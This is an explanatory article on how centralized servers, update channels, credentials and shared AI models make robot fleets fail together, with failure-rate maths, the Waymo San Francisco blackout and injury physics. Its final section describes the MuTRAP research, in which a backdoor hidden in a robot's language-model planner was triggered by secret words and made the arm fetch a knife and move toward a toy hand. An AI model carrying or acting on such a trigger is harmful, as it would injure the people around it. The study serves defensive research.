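# Centralized control of robot fleets as a single point of catastrophic failure

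## What a robot fleet is and how one server commands it

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share a control server, a software supply, a login system or an AI model. Some of the largest fleets work in warehouses, where low, flat machines drive under shelves and carry them to the staff. Hospitals use smaller fleets to deliver linen and meals. Robotaxis also form fleets, as do household robot vacuums that connect to their maker's servers. A robot in a fleet usually steers and brakes on its own but gets its jobs, routes and software from elsewhere. The fleet manager is the server software that assigns tasks, plans routes and sends orders to the robots.

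A fleet manager that tracks every robot's position can keep two of them out of the same aisle, and an engineer who fixes a bug once fixes it for the whole fleet. But this also means the robots depend on shared layers, which are things that every robot in the fleet relies on, such as a server, an update channel, a password or a model. A shared layer can be a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail.

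Robots can also coordinate without a central server. Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno (2026), in *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration*, describe peer-to-peer swarms in which each robot exchanges messages with its neighbours and runs its own planning software. Such a swarm copes better with the loss of any one part or of the outside network, but each robot's reasoning is limited by its small onboard computer and low-bandwidth radio link. Warehouse and hospital fleets mostly use central control instead.

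### From a customer's order to a turning wheel

When someone orders a bottle of shampoo, the warehouse's task system, which tracks orders and stock, finds the shelf that holds the bottle and creates a job to bring that shelf to picking station six. The task system works on a scale of minutes and does not control how the robots drive. If it crashes, the fleet manager can still finish the jobs it already has, but then the robots run out of work.

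VDA 5050 is a voluntary public specification for the messages between fleet managers and mobile robots, published by the German carmakers' association VDA and the German machine builders' association VDMA. The current version is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). Under this specification, the fleet manager chooses a robot for each job, resolves blockages, sends robots to charge, and handles doors, gates and lifts. It also computes the route for robots that follow fixed lines.

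The fleet manager holds a map of the site as a graph, in which nodes are places and edges are the paths between them. The graph can include restrictions, such as barring wide robots from a narrow aisle. These restrictions stay on the server, and the fleet manager applies them by leaving forbidden edges out of the orders it sends. If a robot receives a forbidden edge by mistake, it has no copy of the rule to check it against. Some robots hold a set of no-go zones and must stop and report an error if they enter one, but those zones also come from the fleet manager.

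An order is a sequence of nodes and edges with actions attached, such as picking up a load. The fleet manager releases only the first part, called the *base*, which the robot should drive. The rest is the *horizon*, a preview that the robot must not enter yet. The last node of the base is the *decision point*. If an order has five nodes and the fleet manager has released three, the robot stops at the third unless an update has extended the base by then. When traffic is light, the update comes early and the robot does not have to brake.

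Releasing the route piece by piece keeps robots apart and limits how far a robot can travel on old instructions. Wireless networks lose messages, so the server has to assume that the robot has already driven any base the fleet manager has sent, and VDA therefore rules out changing it. Every robot must support cancel, pause and resume commands, but the specification treats cancellation as unreliable for the same reason, so nobody can be sure of taking back a wrong order for the stretch already released.

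The fleet manager sends orders over MQTT, a messaging protocol in which every message to every robot passes through a relay program called the broker. Delivery is best-effort, so if no status report confirms an order, the fleet manager can send it again, and the robot ignores any duplicate.

When the order arrives, the robot's main computer checks it. The robot must reject an order that is malformed, starts too far from the robot's position, refers to an unknown map, or calls for something the robot cannot do, such as lifting higher than its maximum height. It must also reject a new order while another is still active. These checks all concern whether the robot can carry out the order, so an order to take a heavy load to the wrong place will pass if it is correctly written and physically possible.

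The main computer then works out where the robot is and steers it along the route, correcting many times a second. Amazon says that Hercules, the drive unit that carries its shelves, makes key decisions about its own movement but takes overall direction from central planning software. Hercules finds its position from a grid of coded markers on the floor and uses a forward-facing 3D camera to tell people, shelves and other robots apart. A robot of this kind can avoid a box in the aisle without the server, but it needs the server to assign its task. When a VDA 5050 robot loses its connection, it keeps its order and drives on to the last released node.

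The main computer sends speed commands to the motor controller, a small circuit that measures each wheel's speed and adjusts the current to hold it at the requested speed. The controller has no information about shelves or customers. If the main computer freezes and new commands stop arriving, a well-designed controller stops the wheels. Motors, lifts, pumps and other parts that act on the world are called actuators, and the ones in a warehouse are strong. Amazon says its Hercules robot can lift and move up to 1,250 pounds (567 kg) of stock.

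*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the layers divide roughly here. A machine needs corrections within milliseconds to stay stable, while safety supervision works over seconds, optimisation over minutes, and model training over far longer. The paper reviews research since 2012 and concludes that remote servers suit the slow, data-heavy functions, while fast safety-critical loops usually need a computer on or near the machine. Many industrial vehicles also have a laser scanner or bumper that halts them when something comes too close, without waiting for the server. These stops are often safety-rated, meaning that their makers designed and assessed them to a functional-safety standard with a stated limit on dangerous failures.

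A VDA 5050 robot sends a state message back to the fleet manager whenever something relevant happens, such as a new order, a passed node, a change of load or an error, and at least every 30 seconds. The message gives the last node, the nodes still ahead, the progress of each action, the battery level and any errors, graded on four levels from warning to fatal. It also shows whether an emergency stop is active and whether something has entered the robot's protective field. The fleet manager uses these messages to detect that an aisle is free again, release the next stretch, and notify the task system that the shelf has arrived.

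Failed tasks go back through the same loop and create new work. Amazon's Vulcan arms reach into shelves that the drive units bring them. In early 2025, about 19.4% of requests went to human workers because the arm's planning had failed, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese business report on Amazon's robots. A shelf with an unpicked item then has to make another trip, which software has to schedule.

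### One manager for robots of several makers

VDA 5050 specifies the format of the messages but leaves the traffic logic to whoever builds the fleet manager. Open-RMF, a free software framework, provides that logic for buildings with robots from several makers. In its introduction to the framework, the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) gives the example of a cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same corridor. Robots from a single maker avoid each other because one system tracks them all, but robots from different makers have no shared system, and they compete for the same lifts, doors and chargers.

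Open-RMF leaves the makers' fleet managers in place and adds a layer above them. The core of this layer is the traffic schedule, a database of where every robot in the building is due to travel. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how fleet managers use it. Each one reports its planned routes to the schedule and plans around those already there. When the schedule shows an upcoming conflict, the fleet managers involved negotiate by submitting their preferred routes and responding to each other's proposals with routes that would accommodate them. A separate program, the judge, picks the set of proposals that they will all follow. The company that installs the system supplies the judge and can write it so that emergency jobs always take priority.

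Open-RMF assigns tasks through a similar exchange. Each fleet connects to the common system through a fleet adapter, a program that translates between the maker's software and Open-RMF. According to OSRF's *Fleet Adapter Tutorial (Python)*, the core system sends a request to the adapters, they reply with the status and availability of their robots, and the core system selects a fleet for the job.

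The maker's interface determines how much the common layer can command. Under what OSRF calls full control, Open-RMF sets each robot's path. Under "traffic light" control, it can only pause and resume robots. A read-only fleet reports where its robots are and takes no commands. OSRF allows at most one such fleet in a shared space, because deadlock would be nearly impossible to avoid with two. OSRF rates full control as the most efficient level and the best at handling surprises. However, a fault in the common layer could misdirect a robot under full control, while under traffic-light control it could only delay the robot or let it go at the wrong moment.

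Singapore's public hospitals are adopting this arrangement as a matter of policy. According to The Robot Report, the framework launched in 2018 and its users include Changi General Hospital and Changi Airport. The health ministry has since recognised RoMi-H, a healthcare version of Open-RMF, as the integration platform for automation in all public healthcare institutions, and Changi General Hospital runs a yearly programme to test and certify the companies that may connect robots to it. In *Sengkang General Hospital (SKH)*, a case study by the robot maker Mobile Industrial Robots, a deputy director of the hospital looks forward to a central platform "that manages every door and lift in the hospital". Such a platform would control part of the building as well as the robots, so a fault in it would also affect nurses waiting for a lift.

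ISO, the international standards body, is preparing a standard, ISO 21423, for data exchange between mobile robots and fleet managers. Ten companies took part in its first public demonstration at the Automate 2026 trade show, according to a company announcement in AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026). A common standard frees buyers from relying on a single supplier and makes it easier to put more machines, from more makers, under one manager.

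### Where the server stands

A warehouse or hospital robot often takes its orders from a server in the same building. David Bensoussan, an engineer who builds update systems for robot fleets, recommends three layers: the robot, one or more edge servers at each site, and a single hub that all sites share. The robots have no internet access. Each edge server opens an encrypted tunnel to the hub, the hub never opens a connection to a site, and no site can reach another through the hub. The edge server hosts the application the robots depend on and stores the operating-system images they boot from. By default, each site has only one edge server, so it must buy a second to keep its fleet connected through a hardware failure.

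Homes have no middle layer. A robot vacuum or mower typically connects through the household Wi-Fi straight to its maker's cloud service, which relays commands from the owner's phone and delivers over-the-air updates (new software sent through a network). Bensoussan advises against this two-layer arrangement for industrial sites. He calls it fragile because the fleet connection depends on the robot's own uptime, and exposed because the internet reaches into the robot's local network. A household, however, has no technician to install anything better. The robot mostly controls its own cleaning, and many machines will still start at the press of a button when the cloud is down. But the group of robots sharing a server grows from the ten machines in one building to every connected machine that uses the maker's service, in however many countries.

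A robotaxi cannot rely on a mobile signal at every junction, so the driving software runs in the car, while the operator's servers assign trips and distribute maps and software. When the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request to remote assistance, a team of people who answer its questions or tell it how to proceed. At Waymo, the American robotaxi company, these people give guidance while the car's software continues to drive. Like a server, the team is shared across the fleet, and one large enough for the usual number of requests may be far too small when half the fleet needs help at the same moment.

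### The four shared layers

Despite these differences, the same four dependencies recur: the control server, the update channel, the credentials and the AI model. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes all four at Agility Robotics, where Bogle and Corpuz work. The company rents out humanoid robots to warehouses and factories and runs them through two platforms. One, called Arc, assigns work. The other manages the robots as devices, delivering software, settings, calibrations, AI models and passwords over the air and handling each robot's digital identity.

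The control server consists of the fleet manager and its broker. It has the most direct control over the robots and can move them within seconds, but where each site has its own server, that control is limited to the site. The update channel, which determines what software the robots run, acts more slowly but reaches more robots, often those of all the maker's customers. Robots and servers use credentials, such as passwords, keys and certificates, to verify each other's identity. If these expire, the robots may be unable to connect to the server, and an attacker who obtains them may be able to pose as the server.

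Some AI models run on a server that many robots query, while others run on the robots themselves, with a copy on each machine. Onboard copies remove the dependence on a network link, but the model is still a shared layer because every copy contains the same mistakes. A model also need not control arms or wheels directly. Amazon's DeepFleet is a traffic model that coordinates the movement of the company's warehouse robots, and Amazon expects it to cut their travel time by 10%.

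Amazon's fleet also shows that the number of robots a fault can reach depends heavily on the software layer where it occurs. In mid-2025 the company announced its one millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities, and in October 2026 the total was still "more than a million". Most of these robots move and transport goods. Only a few thousand are arms that can grasp items or parcels, though 虎嗅网 reports that Amazon plans to more than double the number of arms during 2026. A million robots across 300 sites is about 3,300 per site. A fault in one site's planning server would therefore reach a few thousand robots, while a fault in software common to every site could in principle reach all of them. The larger figure is an upper limit, because Amazon did not specify in its announcement whether DeepFleet runs as one service or separately at each site, and a fleet of several robot types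 does not run on one identical program.

Bogle and Corpuz state the general point on a slide as the equation "Cloud Dependency = Blast Radius". Blast radius is engineers' slang for how much damage one fault can cause.

### All stopped, all wrong, or under someone else's command

The simplest outcome of a fault in a shared layer is that all the robots stop. If the server crashes, the broker goes down or a certificate expires, robots that follow VDA 5050 drive to their decision points and wait. Engineers usually mean this when they talk about a single point of failure. The stoppage costs money in a fenced warehouse, but a stationary robot can itself be a hazard in a hospital corridor or on a level crossing.

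In the next case, the robots keep working but all do the wrong thing, because the server sends well-formed messages with bad content, such as an outdated map, a speed limit with a misplaced decimal point, or a model that misjudges a new kind of floor. VDA 5050 lists changing the maximum speed and opening or closing areas among the fleet manager's normal functions, so a wrong value looks just like a right one. The status reports may also look healthy, since the robots are carrying out their orders successfully. The fault is therefore harder to notice than a standstill and can last longer.

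Finally, an intruder with valid credentials could command the fleet and do harm with its ordinary orders to drive, lift and update. Unlike an accident, such an attack would happen at a time and against a target that the intruder chose. VDA leaves cybersecurity measures outside its specification and notes, in its instructions for renewing certificates, that a robot cannot verify the sender of an immediate command. Protection therefore has to come from the secured connection to the broker and from whoever configures it.

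Ali and colleagues list outages, misconfigured services, unsafe model updates and compromised credentials among the ways cloud-based control can fail. These failures need different remedies. A spare server helps when the main one crashes, but not against a bad order, because the spare works from the same data and would send the same order, and an intruder with valid credentials may be able to log in to both. A worker on the floor still has one option under VDA 5050, which is to switch robots to manual mode one at a time. Each robot then drops its order, and the fleet manager is not allowed to send it another.

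## Why shared control makes failures happen together

Two failures are independent if one does not change the odds of the other. When a worn wheel stops one warehouse robot, the robot in the next aisle is as likely to finish its shift as before. But when a server sends a wrong speed limit to one robot, it has probably sent the same limit to the others too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes many machines fail together.

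In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why a machine failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. If a technician mistypes a speed limit, the typing error is the root cause, and the server that copies it to every robot is the coupling factor. To find coupling factors, Rausand looks for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Robot fleets deliberately have most of these similarities, but some coupling factors lie outside the fleet. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions in many industries depend on a few cloud and model providers, so two rival companies' fleets can fail from the same cause, which neither company controls.

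### The beta-factor model

The most widely used way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model. It takes the rate λ at which one unit fails from any cause and splits it in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures of a single unit and the second covers failures that hit all units at once, so β is the share of failures that have a common cause.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect one every ten days on average, and the probability of ten on the same day is about 2 in 100 million billion.

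If β is 1%, each robot is as likely to fail as before, but one hundredth of that chance, or 1 in a million per day, comes from a cause that hits the whole fleet. The expected number of failures is still 0.1 a day, with 0.099 from robots that fail alone and 0.001 from the shared cause. But once in a million days, or about 2,700 years, all 1,000 robots fail together. Across 1,000 such fleets, each with its own shared layers, this happens to one of them about every 2.7 years. If the shared cause is instead a fault in one maker's update channel that all 1,000 fleets depend on, the interval goes back to 2,700 years, but a million robots fail at once. The average number of failures per robot is the same in all these cases.

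The 1% is a guess, and it may be low. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and the parts that act on their signals. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found more common-cause failures than engineers usually assume. They suggest values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. With the 12% they suggest for shutdown valves, the invented fleet would fail as a whole every 228 years, and one of the 1,000 fleets would do so every 12 weeks.

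Valves and gas detectors are a poor guide to robots, so β for a robot fleet could be higher or lower than the figure for that equipment. Robots in a fleet often run identical software, which should raise β. But if most dangerous failures come from worn brakes and dirty sensors, β will be low. Hauge and colleagues also found large differences between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

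The model is also crude because it lets only one unit fail or all of them, while real faults can hit part of a fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 fault incidents during a run with 96 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, such as a computer running out of memory, and these affected 18 robots for a median of 15 minutes. Nine hardware faults affected six robots, and 74 robots had no recorded fault of any kind. Treating every shared fault as fleet-wide would overstate the danger here, though a single run could easily miss a rare event that stops all 96.

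### When the tow trucks run out

Engineers mostly use the beta-factor model for backup equipment, such as two pressure sensors on one tank, where the danger is that both fail. Robots in a fleet are rarely backups for one another. Each dangerous failure does harm by itself, and 1,000 at once can do far more harm than 1,000 spread over several years, because repair and rescue services plan for ordinary days.

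Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city has ten tow crews and that each takes half an hour to clear a robot. If 1,000 robots break down one at a time, each blocks its lane for half an hour, for a total of 500 hours. If all 1,000 break down together, the last one waits 50 hours and the average wait is about 25, so the total is about 25,000 hours, fifty times as much. Once every crew is busy, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of stranded robots.

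Drivers can get around one disabled car, but not a row of them across every lane. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated traffic after an attack had disabled many cars at once. They found that the outcome on a multi-lane road follows percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered obstacles join into a barrier. If cars stop at random places on a three-lane road, doubling their number makes a full blockage at any given spot about eight times as likely. Vivek and colleagues also applied their model to Manhattan's street network and found the city vulnerable to such an attack.

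A mild case of such a shared failure occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area that day, without notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself.

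SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a hearing on the incident in March 2026. At least 63 cars needed someone to come and move them. At least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire itself. (SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops.) Waymo's hotline for first responders jammed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

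The root cause was the blackout. The coupling factors were a cautious rule in every car's software and the single remote assistance operation that all the cars shared. The cars followed the rule as designed, and Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages.

### Nuisance or catastrophe

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) classes a computer attack as a threat to society, rather than an annoyance, if its target is unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or if it spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. Robots can also injure people directly, so the criterion for fleets has to include danger to people nearby. A fleet failure is a catastrophe when it puts more people in danger of death or lasting injury than helpers can reach in time.

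Whether a fleet-wide failure is catastrophic depends on its consequences, not just on how many robots stop. A few dozen stopped vehicles could cause a catastrophe if they block the only road out of a burning district. Ten thousand stopped robot vacuums would be a nuisance, and even a warehouse standstill that costs millions would not be a catastrophe.

Judging by the facts from the hearing, San Francisco did not cross that line, although a 40-minute delay to an ambulance can kill. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) describes city officials' fear that stalled cars could obstruct an evacuation in a larger disaster. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, told Reuters in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Koopman and another specialist,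 Missy Cummings, think operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The tow-truck figures support their proposal, because a city's success in coping with 50 stranded cars is little evidence that it could cope with 1,000.

### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. Geer and six other security specialists applied this argument to computing when Microsoft Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. They wrote that spare machines do not help against an attack that can reach them all, so they recommended using more than one kind of system.

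Schneier, one of the seven, later revised the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and protective software, which is why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and skill, and one system that experts have secured can be safer than two that nobody knows well. Using two systems instead of one adds little protection and gives attackers a second set of flaws to try. Schneier still considers monoculture dangerous but thinks protecting existing systems is more important.

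Robot fleets probably have fewer of the accidental differences that saved most computers from Storm, because an operator generally wants every robot of a type to have the same software version and settings, and uses the update channel to keep them the same. Diversity is expensive here too, since a second make of robot needs its own spare parts, training and safety assessment.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, favour a compromise in which everyone runs the same product but software automatically varies each copy, so that an attack built for one may fail on another. This can stop an intruder who relies on the program's internal layout, but every copy would still apply a speed limit with a misplaced decimal point.

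*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared system can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next name on the same list, though a new evaluation of the remaining candidates might have found someone better. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if they both used their own less accurate evaluators.

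*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing selfishly still get at least half the best achievable total, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof assumes that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that assumption, the loss from selfish choices can be arbitrarily large.

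A fleet manager largely avoids the hiring firms' problem because it assigns each robot its jobs and aisles. The problem could return where several companies' robots use the same model without a common manager, for example if every robotaxi in a city picks the same clear side street. If the hiring result carries over, this crowding would waste only a limited amount of time, and the serious danger would be a shared model that makes the same mistake in every robot.

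### What central control buys

Central control can also prevent accidents. Transport and Logistics ME's *The Power and Perils of Centrally Controlled Logistics Robots* gives the example of a warehouse spill, where the fleet manager can reroute every affected robot at once. Central control can also enforce the same speed limit near people for the whole fleet, and staff who know what a robot will do are less likely to step in front of it.

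A fleet also learns faster than a single robot. At the hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, one robot would have a dangerous failure about every 27 years. Engineers with data from 1,000 robots would see one every ten days and could correct the cause in all of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a system that does some of this automatically. Its 96 robots recorded 9,834 task attempts in the run, and the training method uses both the successes and the circumstances of the failures.

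The channel that quickly delivers repairs to a whole fleet can spread a fault just as fast. Within days of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced fleet-wide updates to give the cars information about power outages. By the end of January, Waymo could mark a blacked-out region for its cars, which reduces their requests for help. It also had an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights.

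### A better average against a worse extreme

All this lowers λ, the average failure rate. Whether that justifies a more harmful worst case depends on β and on *k*, which is how many times more harm a failure does when robots fail together (about 50 in the tow-truck example). If a lone failure does one unit of harm, the average failure in a centrally controlled fleet does (1 − β) + β*k* = 1 + β(*k* − 1) units. Central control therefore reduces expected harm, compared with robots that fail independently, only if it divides the failure rate by more than 1 + β(*k* − 1).

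| Cut in failure rate needed to break even | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1% | none | 8% | 33% | 91% |
| β = 12% | none | 52% | 85% | 99% |

For robots that stop behind a warehouse fence, *k* may be close to 1, so almost any safety gain makes central control worthwhile. For vehicles on public roads, *k* could be much larger, so central control would have to prevent a large share of ordinary accidents to make up for the rare accident that involves many vehicles at once. An operator can improve this tradeoff by releasing updates in stages or dividing the fleet, since both reduce the number of robots that fail together.

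Expected harm is a reasonable guide as long as a city can recover from the worst day, but if it can't, the harm on that day must be considered separately. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) studies groups of AI agents that share a model, using expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. It concludes that adding more agents does not dilute the loss from a bad model update.

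The invented fleet behaves the same way. If its robots fail independently, then on the worst day in a million about four fail in a fleet of 1,000 (0.4%) and about 150 in a fleet of a million (0.015%), so the share that fails shrinks as the fleet grows. With a β of 1%, every robot fails on that day at either fleet size.

An article in ACM Queue treats the choice between all-alike and all-different systems as a minimax problem, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Applied strictly, this approach would rule out a shared fleet even if it saved many lives in ordinary years. It makes more sense to use it to limit how many robots may share a layer when their joint failure would be a catastrophe.

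Such a limit is hard to set because a fleet's accident history contains almost no information about β. With a β of 1%, the invented fleet has about a 0.4% chance of failing as a whole within ten years. Its operator will almost certainly see some 365 separate dangerous failures in that time, about as many as if β were zero. Those ten years of figures would give a good estimate of λ, but the operator can only estimate β by examining what the robots share.

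## How sprayers, lifters and vehicles become dangerous

The harm a bad command can do depends on the robot's actuators. If a command doubles the speed limit, a robot vacuum might chip a skirting board, while an automated forklift might break someone's leg. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, notes that software that is harmless on its own can be hazardous once it drives motors, and that an instruction without any harmful wording can still cause dangerous movement. For example, a routine order to lower a forklift's forks could injure someone standing under them.

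Robots have safeguards against such accidents, including bumpers and door switches. Some of these work no matter what the server sends, but others work only while commands stay within the range the designer expected. A single bad command from a shared server can defeat the second kind across a whole fleet.

### Moving mass

Robotaxis, automated forklifts, driverless tractors and hospital delivery carts can all injure people by running into them. A machine of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². A 1,500 kg vehicle moving at 2 m/s, the speed of a slow jog, has 3,000 joules, while a 90 kg robot mower at 1 m/s has only 45.

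Industrial vehicles usually use a laser scanner to protect people nearby. The zone it monitors must be longer than the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s and 4 metres from 4 m/s. A 2-metre zone therefore protects people at 2 m/s, but not if someone mistakenly sets the speed limit on the server to 4 m/s. In better designs, a safety-rated controller measures the actual wheel speed instead of relying on the server's limit, lengthens the zone to match, and brakes if the vehicle exceeds a fixed maximum.

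Only part of the kinetic energy goes into the body of the person hit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the model that engineers use to work out how much. It treats the robot (mass *M*) and the person (mass *m*) as two blocks with a spring between them, which stands for soft tissue. When the robot hits a person who is standing still, the spring compresses until both blocks move at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds

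E = ½ × *Mm*/(*M* + *m*) × *v*²

and the rest of the energy remains in the forward motion of robot and person. If a wall behind the person prevents that motion, *m* is in effect infinite and the spring takes everything. For a person of 75 kg, the formula gives these values:

| | Kinetic energy | Into a person free to move | Into a person against a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kg vehicle at 2 m/s | 3,000 J | 143 J | 3,000 J |
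| 90 kg mower at 1 m/s | 45 J | 20 J | 45 J |

The model is crude because it treats a whole person as one block, though a hand or a head has far less mass, and it leaves out any fall afterwards. But it does show why a wall matters so much. The vehicle delivers seven times as much energy as the mower to someone who is free to move away, and 67 times as much to someone trapped against a wall.

### Crushing and lifting

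Some machines can crush a person even when they aren't driving. Amazon's Hercules raises shelves with up to 567 kg of stock, and an automated forklift can raise a one-tonne pallet by 3 metres. The raised pallet stores about 29,000 joules (mass times gravity times height), nearly ten times the energy of the moving vehicle. Cutting the power is therefore safe only if a brake or valve holds the load. If a machine has already trapped someone, an emergency stop may hold them there until somebody reverses the lift.

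Many warehouses keep their robots behind a fence and stop them when someone opens the gate. This protects people whatever the server commands, provided that the gate switch stops the motors directly and doesn't just send a message to the fleet manager. Forklifts that share aisles with people have no fence, and their scanners mostly cover the direction of travel, so a person under a raised load may be safe only as long as the server doesn't order the forks down.

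### How hard a robot may touch a person

In some factories, robot arms work within reach of people, handing them parts or holding a workpiece. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of contact between these robots and people, and in 2025 ISO added the limits unchanged to its main standard for industrial robots. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults to find the point at which pressure became painful.

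The lower limits apply to slow, sustained contact, such as when a robot arm clamps a hand against a table. For an impact of less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force and pressure, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

Engineers then convert the force limit into a speed limit that the robot can obey before any contact. In the spring model, tissue with stiffness *k* stores *F*²/2*k* joules when the force reaches *F*. Setting this equal to E gives the highest permissible speed:

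*v* = *F* / √(*kμ*), where *μ* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*)

Doubling the allowed force therefore doubles the allowed speed. A heavier robot has to move more slowly, but extra weight makes little difference once the robot is much heavier than the body part it might hit.

The standard is for factories. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The part for robot manufacturers now explicitly excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, household products and machines that lift people, so it doesn't cover a home robot that bumps into a toddler. The Mainz study doesn't cover that case either, because its volunteers were healthy adults.

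Under the 2025 edition, a robot also no longer counts as collaborative by itself. Only a complete application, including the tool and task, can qualify. The installer assesses specific movements with a specific tool, and the effective mass in the formula changes with the arm's posture. If an over-the-air update gives every arm in a fleet a new path or gripper routine, the old assessment may no longer apply at any site, even though each arm stays within its force limit.

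### Blades and held tools

The mower's 45 joules include only its forward motion, not its blades. A hypothetical 500-watt blade motor supplies another 45 joules every 0.09 seconds while it runs. A blade also concentrates force on a very small area. Suppose the pressure limit is 200 newtons per square centimetre. A rounded pad touching one square centimetre of skin can press with up to 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg, before reaching the limit. An edge 5 mm long and 0.1 mm wide reaches it at one newton, about the weight of an apple.

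Lawn mowers injure about 10,000 children a year, and about 5% of these injuries result in amputations, according to *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*. In the United States, mowers are the third leading cause of amputations in children. These figures cover mowers in general, so they show how severe blade injuries can be but don't measure how often robotic mowers cause them.

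Many robot mowers have small pivoting blades that fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, while others have fixed blades that stay exposed. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 robotic mowers for the injuries they would cause to hedgehogs and concluded that some models could kill them. The researchers used a separate category for cases in which a mower did not detect a young hedgehog.

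Mowers also commonly have sensors that stop the blades when someone lifts or tilts the machine, and these can work without the server. Keeping children off the lawn is up to the owner, who needs to know when the mower will run. An internet-connected machine such as the Yarbo can receive a start command from somewhere else, so the owner may not know.

A robot arm can pick up a knife. Researchers know less about injuries from edged and pointed tools than about those from blunt impacts (Kirschner, 2024, *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*). For that study, researchers dropped such objects on pig claws and chicken drumsticks as stand-ins for human hands. A follow-up with pendulums, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and Elshani, 2024), found a low probability of cuts and of bone or tendon injuries when a lightweight robot moved at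 less than 0.5 m/s. This finding applies to a hand that is free to move away, unlike one resting on a cutting board.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) staged roughly that situation with a toy knife and a toy hand in *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS. They hid a harmful behaviour in the robot's planning software that secret words in a request would activate. Asked to serve an apple, with one of those words added, the robot fetched the apple, picked up the knife and went for the hand. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, presented the test as one of a hacked humanoid, but the robot was a single arm on a wheeled base.

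In tests with seven language models, the secret words produced the harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time, and more than 99% of ordinary requests led to no harmful action. Those rates are for written plans. The run with the real arm showed that hardware can carry out such a plan, but it did not provide a success rate.

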